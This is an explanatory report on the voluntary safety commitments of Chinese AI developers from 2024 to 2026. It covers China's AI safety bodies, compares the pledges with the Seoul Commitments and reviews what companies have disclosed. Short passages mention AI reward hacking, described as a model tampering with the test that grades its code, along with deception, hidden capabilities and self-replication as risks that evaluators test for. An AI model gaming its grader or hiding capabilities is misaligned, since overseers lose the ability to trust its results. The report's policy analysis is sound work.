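# Chinese AI developers' safety commitments and China's AI safety bodies, 2024–2026

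## Background: the institutions, the Seoul model and the word for safety

Since late 2024, Chinese AI companies and state-linked research bodies have adopted a series of voluntary safety measures for advanced AI. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge modelled on the promises companies made in Seoul that May. In February 2025, a group of institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, with the British and American institutes founded in late 2023 as its models. After that launch, Chinese laboratories published frameworks and test results on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

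### The Seoul Commitments

A voluntary frontier safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will handle the worst risks of its most capable models. No regulator enforces it. The standard example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The companies that signed promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

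AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain most of the substance. A signatory commits to assess the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, give concrete examples of what would cross them, and explain which safeguards will keep its models below them. Finally, it must set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold and, "in the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

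Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. It would write down how much help would be intolerable, then test whether the model exceeded that limit. If it did, the developer would add safeguards (training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, restricting access) and test again. If the safeguards could not bring the risk below the limit, the developer's commitment would require it to keep the model off the market, and perhaps to stop building it.

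The weak point of the commitments is that each company chooses its own threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It takes advice from its home government "as appropriate" and may withhold commercially sensitive details. The definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a firm some months behind the leaders could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it. Companies agree to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), but there is no specific provision for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Several Chinese developers release their best models in that form. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added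 that regulation would have to accompany it.

Still, the Seoul Commitments are more than a statement of good intentions, because they call for a public document by a set date and anyone can check whether a company has produced one.

Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed one from China, Zhipu AI, which develops large language models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already signed a statement on red lines for AI development that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing that March. Two more Chinese firms joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as MiniMax, which makes multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive,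 founded to build open-source language models. Three of the twenty signatories were then Chinese. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek were not on the list, although all five had signed the domestic pledge two months earlier.

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written in 2024, lists three core functions of the British and American institutes: technical research, above all testing whether models have dangerous capabilities; work on standards; and cooperation at home and abroad. In October 2023, the UK government wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that it expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could jump well past the state of the art, and it warned of the consequences for cyberattacks and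 biology. Officials had no independent way to find out what such models could do. Britain responded days later by launching its institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise".

The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI. Vice President Kamala Harris said the institute would write rigorous standards for testing models, in a speech quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. Neither body licenses models.

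Japan, Singapore and others followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes, and the institutes formed an international network that planned its first meeting for November 2024. China had no national institute, but several state-linked organisations did parts of the same work, and foreign officials looking for a counterpart had to guess which one mattered. The British institute, which tests leading systems before their public release, is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

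### The Chinese bodies

Six Chinese organisations recur in what follows:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the industry ministry, oversees the technology sector and promotes its growth.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the ministry's think tank. It has tested AI products since 2018, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations. Experts told *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell.
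- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry consortium that CAICT runs. It issued the December 2024 pledge.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the cyberspace regulator, is both the main online censor and the most powerful AI regulator. Companies need its approval before they offer a chatbot to the public.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, is the state's economic planner, with wide influence over investment and industrial policy.
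- Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It belongs formally to the national standards body, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the cyberspace regulator.

These bodies belong to separate chains of command, with the industry ministry, CAICT and AIIA on one side and the cyberspace regulator and TC260 on the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote that several parts of the Chinese state were competing for leadership on AI governance (Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). So a promise companies make through AIIA and a test the cyberspace regulator imposes on them may carry the same label but come from offices with different aims.

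### Anquan, content security and catastrophic risk

That label is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen behaviour and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Chinese officials also apply *anquan* to national security and the control of information. For years senior leaders called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan reads the phrase, in context, as a call for sovereign control over the technology, with little bearing on whether the systems themselves behave safely. Translations of the same document can also differ. The drafters of China's main national standard for generative AI called it "Basic security requirements" in English, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in its translation.

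That standard is also the clearest example of content security, the regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically unwelcome material out of AI outputs. The binding rule behind it dates from 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English text of the rule, has the key clause in Article 4: generated content must adhere to core socialist values and must not subvert state power. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, turns this into a test that a company can run. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) has the details:

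- An appendix lists 31 types of risk. Incitement to subvert state power comes first, and the rest include ethnic hatred, pornography, discrimination by age or region, infringement of intellectual property and defamation.
- The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 types, and updates it at least once a month.
- At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk.
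- A further bank of at least 500 questions checks that the model refuses what it should refuse, and another 500 check that it does not refuse ordinary questions about China's political system, history or ethnic groups.

None of the 31 entries names biological weapons or loss of human control. An earlier TC260 document, from February 2024, had at least urged companies to attend to "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and the misuse of AI to develop weapons, without prescribing any tests for them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the first draft of the national standard left the passage out. DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were all among the organisations that drafted the final version, so the companies that signed safety pledges know this kind of testing intimately. It is also the kind they cannot avoid. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*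 (2025), 238 generative AI systems went through government registration in 2024, which brought the total to 302, and the regulators had access to each model before it could launch. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and convenes discussions on it. It has worked with CAICT on collecting good practice in frontier risk management, so it is well informed about these bodies but not detached from them.)

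For catastrophic risk, the nearest equivalent is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, a nonbinding guidance document. It warns that extremists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes that developers keep sensitive data in those fields out of training. For loss of control, it suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click" means of control for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer see this as a real widening of Chinese official thinking, but note that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules to date, and they do not expect that priority to change.

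The two aims call for different evidence. A pass mark of 90 percent is workable for a chatbot that might insult a national hero, but useless for a model that might explain how to culture a pathogen, because one good answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm. Content tests also sample a model's answers to questions, whereas much of the worry about catastrophic risk concerns what a model can do when given tools, time and a harmful goal. A valid high score on a Chinese "safety" benchmark can therefore provide no evidence about biological weapons risk.

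In practice, a single test often covers more than one category. FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a "safety and values" category that checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether its output could assist a cyberattack. A CAICT benchmark of April 2024 dealt mostly with ethics, data and content but included questions about hazardous chemicals and about "anti-human inclinations" in the model. Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from this mixture. In 2024 Sheehan saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared the concern about extreme risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputed the belief that Chinese and Western views were converging and argued that the two ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. To tell what a document means by safety, a reader has to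 check which risks it names and which tests it requires.

### DeepSeek and the question of motive

This was a specialist's subject until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step. Reports held that DeepSeek's free app had not needed the most powerful chips, which US export controls restrict, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a global reckoning over how competitive Chinese models had become. Within weeks, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. For safety, the open weights mattered at least as much as the performance. Poor safeguards in a chatbot that serves Chinese users mainly affect China, whereas those in an open-weight model affect everyone who builds on it. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters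 of Framework 2.0 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. R1 also strengthened talk of a US–China race, which discourages restraint on both sides. Chinese policy advisers were already fond of citing a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Also in January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that disorderly competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a danger both probable and large.

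Chinese concern about catastrophic risk predates all of these pledges. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major state laboratory and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself beyond human ability. He and his co-authors argued that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, signed a similar warning in 2023 with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Academics of this rank advise the government, and Sheehan thinks they have more influence on policy than their American peers.

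China took on no new obligations when it signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in November 2023, and its officials had publicly worried that other countries might shut China out of international AI governance. Sheehan could not tell at the time whether the signature reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". It is similarly unclear how far the companies' later commitments, the new association and the frontier-risk frameworks reflect concern about catastrophic risk, and how far they serve diplomacy, compliance with domestic rules, or reputation.

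## The December 2024 commitments and their 2025 revision

CAICT drafted the December 2024 Commitments and released them through AIIA. The English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), is about 500 words long and has a preamble and six numbered commitments, followed by a list of signatories. The preamble mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", but the stated purpose is to "seize this new round of development opportunities". The companies accept the text as a code of conduct, subject to "the oversight of all stakeholders". The commitments have no auditor, deadlines or penalties.

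### Who signed

The seventeen signatories are a mixed group:

- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
- Start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI
- Older AI specialists: SenseTime and Megvii (computer vision), iFlytek (speech) and Fourth Paradigm (software for businesses)
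- Ant Group, which runs the Alipay payment service, and 360, a cybersecurity company
- Two state-owned telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary

A search for DeepSeek in the English list finds nothing, because the translator translated its registered Chinese name as "DeepQuest". 01.AI likewise appears as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

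Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand, so the signatories that stayed out of the Seoul Commitments may well have had the chance to join. Among strong model developers, the start-up Moonshot AI was the obvious absentee from the domestic launch. Singer ranked its reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1. Five more companies had signed by January 2026.

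Several of the seventeen signatories do not compete at the frontier. Little in the pledge applies only to the most powerful models, probably because it had to suit a face-recognition company and a telecom operator as well as DeepSeek.

### The six commitments

The risk-management commitment (I) is the most detailed. A company must appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, manage risk from development through deployment, and document how it identifies and reduces risks. It must also "define realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model openly. It would be easy to check whether a company has a safety lead and a written process. The baselines are much harder to check because each company chooses its own and need not publish them, and the text gives no example.

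Under the testing commitment (II), specialists must red-team a model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, plus performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These matter to buyers such as hospitals and banks, but a company could test all of them without finding out whether its model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The commitment does not require a minimum amount of testing, an outside tester or a report of the results, so one afternoon of red-teaming might be enough to comply.

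The data commitment (III) is more concrete. It requires companies to detect and deal with data poisoning (corrupted material planted in the training data), encrypt operational data, and control access to trade secrets, personal information and the files users upload. The infrastructure commitment (IV) calls for monitoring of hardware and software, regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and an incident response plan with clear lines of responsibility. An auditor could verify nearly all of this with ordinary cybersecurity methods. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already required companies to protect personal data with measures such as encryption. Both commitments mainly protect the company and its customers from attackers, and have much less bearing on what the model could do to anyone else.

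The transparency commitment (V) is the easiest for an ordinary reader to check. The company must disclose its governance measures, describe a model's capabilities, suitable fields and limitations, and tell the public about potential risks. But it may disclose those risks in a service agreement, and it need not publish its test results.

The last commitment (VI) concerns frontier research. "Frontier" describes the most capable models in the Seoul text but new kinds of application here, which could mislead readers familiar with the Seoul text. The two examples given are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. Companies promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in such applications and to share their findings, a commitment that a single published paper would arguably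 satisfy. "Uncontrollable elements" is the document's closest reference to the worry that AI systems could escape human control.

### Clause by clause against Seoul

The table compares the two texts. Roman numerals refer to the numbered paragraphs of each text, and "best practices" refers to an unnumbered list near the start of the Seoul text.

| Matter | December 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
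|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones | Frontier models and systems only |
| Responsibility within the company | A designated leader and specialised teams (I) | Assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI) |
| Risk assessment | Risk management throughout development and deployment (I) | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) |
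| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines that the company defines (I) | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and specific examples (II) |
| Response when a model exceeds the limit | General processes for mitigation (I) | Explicit processes, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold (IV) |
| Red-teaming | By specialists, before release or update (II) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats (best practices) |
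| Outside evaluation | No provision | Company considers results from independent evaluators and governments, as appropriate (I) |
| Open-source release | "Appropriate" safety measures (I) | No specific provision |
| Training and user data | Checks for poisoning, encryption, access controls (III) | No specific provision |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response (IV) | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights (III, best practices) |
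| Public information | Governance measures, capabilities, suitable fields, limitations, risks (V) | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses (best practices), and how the company is carrying out its commitments (VII) |
| AI-generated content | No provision | Ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images (best practices) |
| Research | Risks in agents and robotics (VI) | Societal risks of frontier models (best practices) |
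| Published framework | None | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

Singer found a strong resemblance between the texts, with some identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. The pledge does appear to borrow from the Seoul document, but mostly from its list of best practices, which repeats almost word for word the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American companies in 2023. The list includes red-teaming and public reporting of capabilities and limitations. It ends with a promise to use AI on "the world's greatest challenges", which in the Chinese pledge becomes "the most pressing challenges faced by society".

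The Chinese drafters took the general duty to manage risk across a model's life, the assignment of responsibility and the written mitigation processes from Seoul's weightier numbered paragraphs, but left out the thresholds and the promise to stop. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the December 2024 Commitments as closely mirroring Seoul's, which is true of the headings but overstates how similar the obligations are. Singer noted that Seoul is fundamentally about red lines and the Chinese text is not. He also wrote that both pledges include red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese wording does not mention severe threats.

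Chinese law already required labels on much synthetic media, so the missing label for AI-generated content matters less than it may seem. The open-source clause is a substantive addition, but the word "appropriate" lets the company decide what the clause requires.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper on the documents in which developers set out their thresholds and safeguards, leaned towards reading the "baselines" in the Chinese pledge as thresholds. It described the pledge as a "similar initiative" to Seoul's and quoted the baseline clause as evidence. But a baseline in security work is normally the minimum protection that every product must have, while a Seoul threshold is a limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could meet every baseline with a model that no safeguard makes safe enough. CAICT mostly uses the word in its ordinary sense. In its report on AI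 safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a safety baseline is something a developer fixes at the design stage, along with a uniform security architecture and standards for admission. The same report also uses the word when describing OpenAI's limits on dangerous models, so a signatory could read "baseline" as "threshold", though nothing obliges it to.

Singer suggests that the drafters may have avoided red lines for economic reasons. Beijing wanted AI to drive growth and was still trying to reassure companies after its pandemic-era crackdown on the technology sector, so a promise to halt development could have looked like overregulation. This seems plausible, though he cites no drafter. CAICT's later report fits his account. In it, CAICT approves of what it describes as a worldwide shift in AI governance from broad, large-scale risks to the practical risks that hold back industry. The report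 summarizes the Seoul Commitments in one sentence, as a promise by companies to complete specified tests before release, and omits the thresholds and the promise not to deploy. The omission may only be for brevity, but it is odd that CAICT, which drafted the Chinese commitments, kept only the part that the two pledges share.

The omission also makes it harder to tell whether a company has broken its commitments. The Seoul Commitments call for each signatory to publish a framework, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three from China, had not done so by November 2025. The December 2024 Commitments do not call for an equivalent document, so breaches cannot be counted in the same way.

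### The 2025 Commitments Framework

The revision came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, in a session that CnAISDA hosted. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. The audience suited that purpose, as it included four Turing Award winners, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, led the release. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the industry ministry, joined him on stage.

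CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven commitments. The first five, on risk management, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency, are nearly identical to those of 2024. The sixth has changed, and the seventh is new.

In the sixth commitment, companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". This is the first wording in either version that clearly covers deliberate misuse with grave consequences, but it names no specific scenario and does not mention biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The revision also drops the 2024 sentence about bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, in both the Chinese and English texts. That sentence contained the pledge's only reference to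 control, and it was cut in the same year that Chinese companies were rushing to release agents. CAICT's announcement presents the change purely as an addition, on preventing frontier risks, and gives no reason for the cut. Perhaps the drafters thought that the general duty to manage risk already covered the deleted points.

The seventh commitment is to strengthen international cooperation. Companies are to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The rest covers public education, skills training and the "global intelligence divide" between people with and without access to AI. The commitment is easy to meet, since a company could go a long way towards it by sending a speaker to WAIC. AI Frontiers judged that the new version put "marginally more emphasis" on cooperation and frontier risk, which is about right.

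Seventeen companies signed the December 2024 commitments. According to the preamble of the July 2025 Framework, "members" of CnAISDA launched it, led by CAICT. Those members are mostly universities and research institutes. The published text ends without a list of companies and does not show whether the 2024 signatories also accepted the new wording on misuse. CAICT said only that it would work with "signing companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing.

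### Two languages, two audiences

CAICT published the Framework in Chinese and English together, and the two versions differ slightly. The most revealing difference is in the preamble, where self-discipline is a key to winning 社会信任 (the trust of society) in the Chinese version but a critical foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community" in the English.

In the English version, China's companies seek the world's confidence, while in the Chinese version they seek the public's. A translator may simply have adapted the line to suit each audience. But the English version of the December 2024 Commitments already included the phrase "the trust of the global community", so its drafters had foreign readers in mind two months before CnAISDA existed. CAICT also used foreign approval to promote the companies' voluntary commitments at home, reporting in its Chinese-language announcement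 of the Framework that foreign colleagues at WAIC had highly praised them. This is good evidence that reputation abroad was one of the aims. It is also consistent with a concern for safety, since a company that took the risks seriously would want credit for doing so.

Some smaller differences between the English and Chinese texts affect the obligations. The "realistic" baselines in the English text are, in Chinese, baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which ties them more closely to the company's own circumstances. The English text has companies "prevent" abuse in high-risk scenarios, but the Chinese verb, 防范, is closer to "guard against", which does not imply success. The English title changed from "Safety" to "Security and Safety", while the Chinese kept the single word *anquan* throughout. The new English title describes the contents better, because the data and infrastructure commitments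 are security measures in the ordinary English sense.

### Why an alliance pledge can matter

The December 2024 Commitments are voluntary, but the industry ministry backs AIIA, the industry association that issued them. Singer argues that this official backing gives the Commitments particular weight, since Chinese industry initiatives tend to follow government priorities.

On 31 May 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), AIIA released a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline and invited comments for a month. The 18 articles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has in full, are mostly principles. AI systems should be explainable and traceable, companies should protect privacy and avoid discrimination, and the industry should gradually build up its own supervision. One article is more direct about control than anything in the 2024 or 2025 texts: humans must be able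 to supervise a system and take it over promptly, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". (The authors were presumably thinking of failures in the systems of the time, such as self-driving cars.)

Binding regulations on recommendation algorithms then took effect in March 2022, followed by regulations on deepfakes and other synthetic content in January 2023. The Carnegie Endowment counted them among the world's earliest and most detailed AI regulations. Singer writes that both were founded on the recommendations of AIIA's working groups, which CAICT officials led, and on the resulting pledge.

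"Foundation" may be too strong. The 2019 draft mentions neither recommendation feeds nor deepfakes, and its principles resemble those in many ethics codes of the period. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, names corporate thought leadership as one influence, alongside face-swap apps and investigative journalism. The cyberspace regulator led on both sets of rules, and the industry ministry co-issued them. The safer reading is that AIIA's work gave officials a vocabulary and a group of experts, while public scandals and the regulator's own priorities determined when the rules came and what they covered.

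If regulators again build on what companies have already promised, the December 2024 Commitments would most likely lead to rules on a responsible leader, red-teaming before release, data protection and documentation. CAICT has begun to turn some of these promises into an industry standard on risk-management capability, with specific requirements for organisation, processes and risk control. Limits on dangerous capabilities would have to come from somewhere else, because neither the original pledge nor its 2025 revision contains any.

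### What the text would require of a dangerous model

A signatory might train a model that can guide someone with basic laboratory training through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen, a step that used to require an expert. The company might also plan to release the model's weights the following month.

Under the December 2024 testing commitment, a developer might never find out that its model could help someone misuse pathogens. The commitment requires red-teaming before release but does not include biology among its priorities, and a thorough test of the model's performance in healthcare and law would miss the danger. The 2025 wording is better because a company that has promised to assess abuse in high-risk scenarios would struggle to justify ignoring pathogens. CAICT, which wrote the pledge, goes further in its 2026 report. The report singles out chemistry and biology as fields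 to check for hidden capabilities, and the methods it describes include honeypot tests, which disguise a probe as a routine task.

The commitments require a company to have a safety lead, a specialised team and a written process for reducing risks, so a red team that finds a model gives real help with biological misuse has someone to report to. The team then compares the result with the company's baseline. The model passes if the baseline covers only illegal content and data leaks, but fails if it covers biological misuse. The commitments do not specify what happens after a failure, though the company would presumably train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter.

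The December 2024 Commitments permit a release at that point, however well or badly the safeguards work. The 2025 Framework, read literally, does too. A critic could argue that a company that cannot prevent the abuse has broken its promise by releasing the model, but the Framework's Chinese verb supports that argument less than its English one. The Seoul commitments would rule out the release if safeguards could not keep the model below the company's threshold. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have made both the December 2024 and Seoul commitments, so whether they could release the model depends on which text they follow and whether they have written a threshold.

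Releasing the weights makes the problem worse, because anyone who downloads the model can strip out the refusals and ignore the filter. The open-source clause requires "appropriate" measures. A conscientious company could read this as requiring it to keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own servers, which would clearly work. Another company could decide that a licence forbidding misuse is enough. CAICT's 2026 report acknowledges that simple after-the-fact safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models, but it does not conclude that some models should stay closed.

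The report is also firmer than the pledge on risk limits. It advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites as an example OpenAI's rule that it would deploy only systems of medium risk or below. CAICT attributes this rule to the 2025 edition of OpenAI's policy, but it comes from the 2023 original. The 2025 edition allows the release of more dangerous models if the safeguards are strong enough. No signatory of the pledge has promised to follow the report's advice.

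The company also would not have to tell the government what its testers had found, whereas Seoul signatories commit to sharing details with their home governments as appropriate. The transparency commitment does require the company to inform the public of potential risks, but a general warning in the service agreement that the model may produce harmful content would probably be enough. People outside the company would then be unable to tell this release from an ordinary one.

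## What the companies have disclosed and done since signing

The December 2024 Commitments ask companies to be open about their safety work, and CAICT set up a section of its website where signatories describe how they carry out the six commitments. CAICT reports that eighteen companies published descriptions there in July 2025 and that twenty-two had signed the Commitments by January 2026.

### What a disclosure contains and who checks it

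Each disclosure is a company's own account of its practices under the pledge's six headings. CAICT says companies supplied material on the structure of their safety teams, risk-management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. It counts 43 items, but the Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether these are separate practices or types of practice. If they are separate practices, the average company described two or three for the pledge's six commitments.

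Readers can learn little from such material, as Alibaba's example shows. According to CAICT, the company manages risk throughout a product's life and has defined compliance points in four areas: personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. CAICT presents this as an example of how a company should draw its red lines, but doesn't say whether it comes from Alibaba's entry on the website. Nor does it say what the rules are or whether a model has ever failed them. Chinese law already binds the company on personal information, content and intellectual property. Only "model security" could plausibly cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

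The iFlytek example is more concrete. According to CAICT, the company audits the code of its training platform and of the interfaces through which customers use its models. The audits look for named flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. An outside auditor could repeat these audits, but they protect the company's systems from attackers and don't test what the model itself could do.

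CAICT cites no Chinese company on frontier risk. Its example of a developer that sets limits on dangerous capabilities is OpenAI, and for tests of deception and hidden abilities it cites Anthropic, OpenAI and the research groups Apollo Research and LASR Labs. CAICT had eighteen Chinese disclosures to draw on, so it seems more likely that none of them described anything comparable than that it preferred famous examples.

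Nobody outside the companies appears to verify the disclosures. CAICT suggests that the industry could use sandbox trials and third parties to check that what companies disclose is true and works in practice, which implies that this had not happened by January 2026. It also explains that checking would be hard because the industry has no agreed safety benchmark, different institutions' results are difficult to compare, and companies vary widely in their ability to test their own models.

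In July 2025, the month of the disclosures, CAICT released results from its own tests of fifteen models from three companies, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Two of the models came from DeepSeek. CAICT found high risks in some models but anonymised most of the results, so readers cannot compare most of these findings with the companies' descriptions of their own safeguards.

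Companies that do not report face no stated consequence, and CAICT describes no procedure for following up with them. Its report gives the number of companies that disclosed, but not their names or how many companies had signed by July 2025. Four of the twenty-two signatories are not among the eighteen that disclosed. They may have joined later, or they may have had nothing to disclose. The main pressure to report is reputational, and perhaps commercial if customers value a disclosure as they do a good CAICT test score.

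According to CAICT's report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff whose cooperation it needs. A signatory can therefore meet the pledge's requirement to appoint a leader and a specialised safety team even if that team has little influence over what the company releases.

### Whether DeepSeek stayed out of a "second round"

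AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the 2025 Commitments Framework. That would be a bad sign, since DeepSeek's open models matter more to the rest of the world than any other Chinese developer's. A reader of the article objected that there had been no second round for companies to sign. According to the reader, the July document was a plan for follow-up work, and DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

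The Framework that CnAISDA released names no signatories. CAICT's report, written six months later, gives a signatory count only for the December 2024 pledge. It describes the Framework separately, as a document that CAICT released to build consensus on international cooperation and frontier risk. Since no list of Framework signatories was published, DeepSeek was not left off one, and its signature on the December 2024 pledge still stands.

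An observer understandably mistook the Framework for a new pledge, because it is written as a set of promises by companies. DeepSeek's own disclosure cannot be confirmed from CAICT's report, which does not name the eighteen companies. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek accepts the Framework's new wording on misuse, but the same is true of Alibaba, Tencent and every other signatory. The episode is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek was more reluctant than its competitors.

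### What the developers publish about their models

A signatory that took the pledge seriously would be expected to publish its safety test results along with its models, as the leading American developers do in documents called system cards. Chinese developers have mostly not done this for catastrophic risks. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* that DeepSeek had run internal evaluations of such risks, citing a person familiar with the matter. The newspaper noted that American firms publish their findings while Chinese companies do not.

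This evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source, at a time when China was promoting its work on AI safety. If it is accurate, it suggests that DeepSeek had motives other than reputation, because a company that wanted only to look responsible would have announced the tests. DeepSeek may have been concerned about the dangers, or it may have expected officials to ask about the tests. Unpublished tests are of little use to anyone who builds on DeepSeek's open-weight models, because they cannot learn which dangers the company looked for or what it found.

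DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, a problem closer to loss of control. Concordia AI included the company's methods against "agentic reward hacking" in its briefing of 15 October 2026. Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well in training without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that grades its code. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent this, because an agent that cheats is a poor product. But the same fault in a more capable system is one of the main fears of people who worry about loss of control.

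The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. FLI also credited Alibaba with two layers of safety work, in the team that builds its Qwen models and in the group's security department. It still gave the company an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

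Tencent's contribution to CAICT's report is about cybersecurity. Its Zhuque Lab built AI Infra Guard, which scans about 30 software components used to run AI systems for known vulnerabilities, and the company tracks new flaws in such components. This work helps anyone who operates a model, but it does not measure whether the model is dangerous. The clearest evidence on MiniMax is still that it lacks the safety framework the Seoul Commitments call for.

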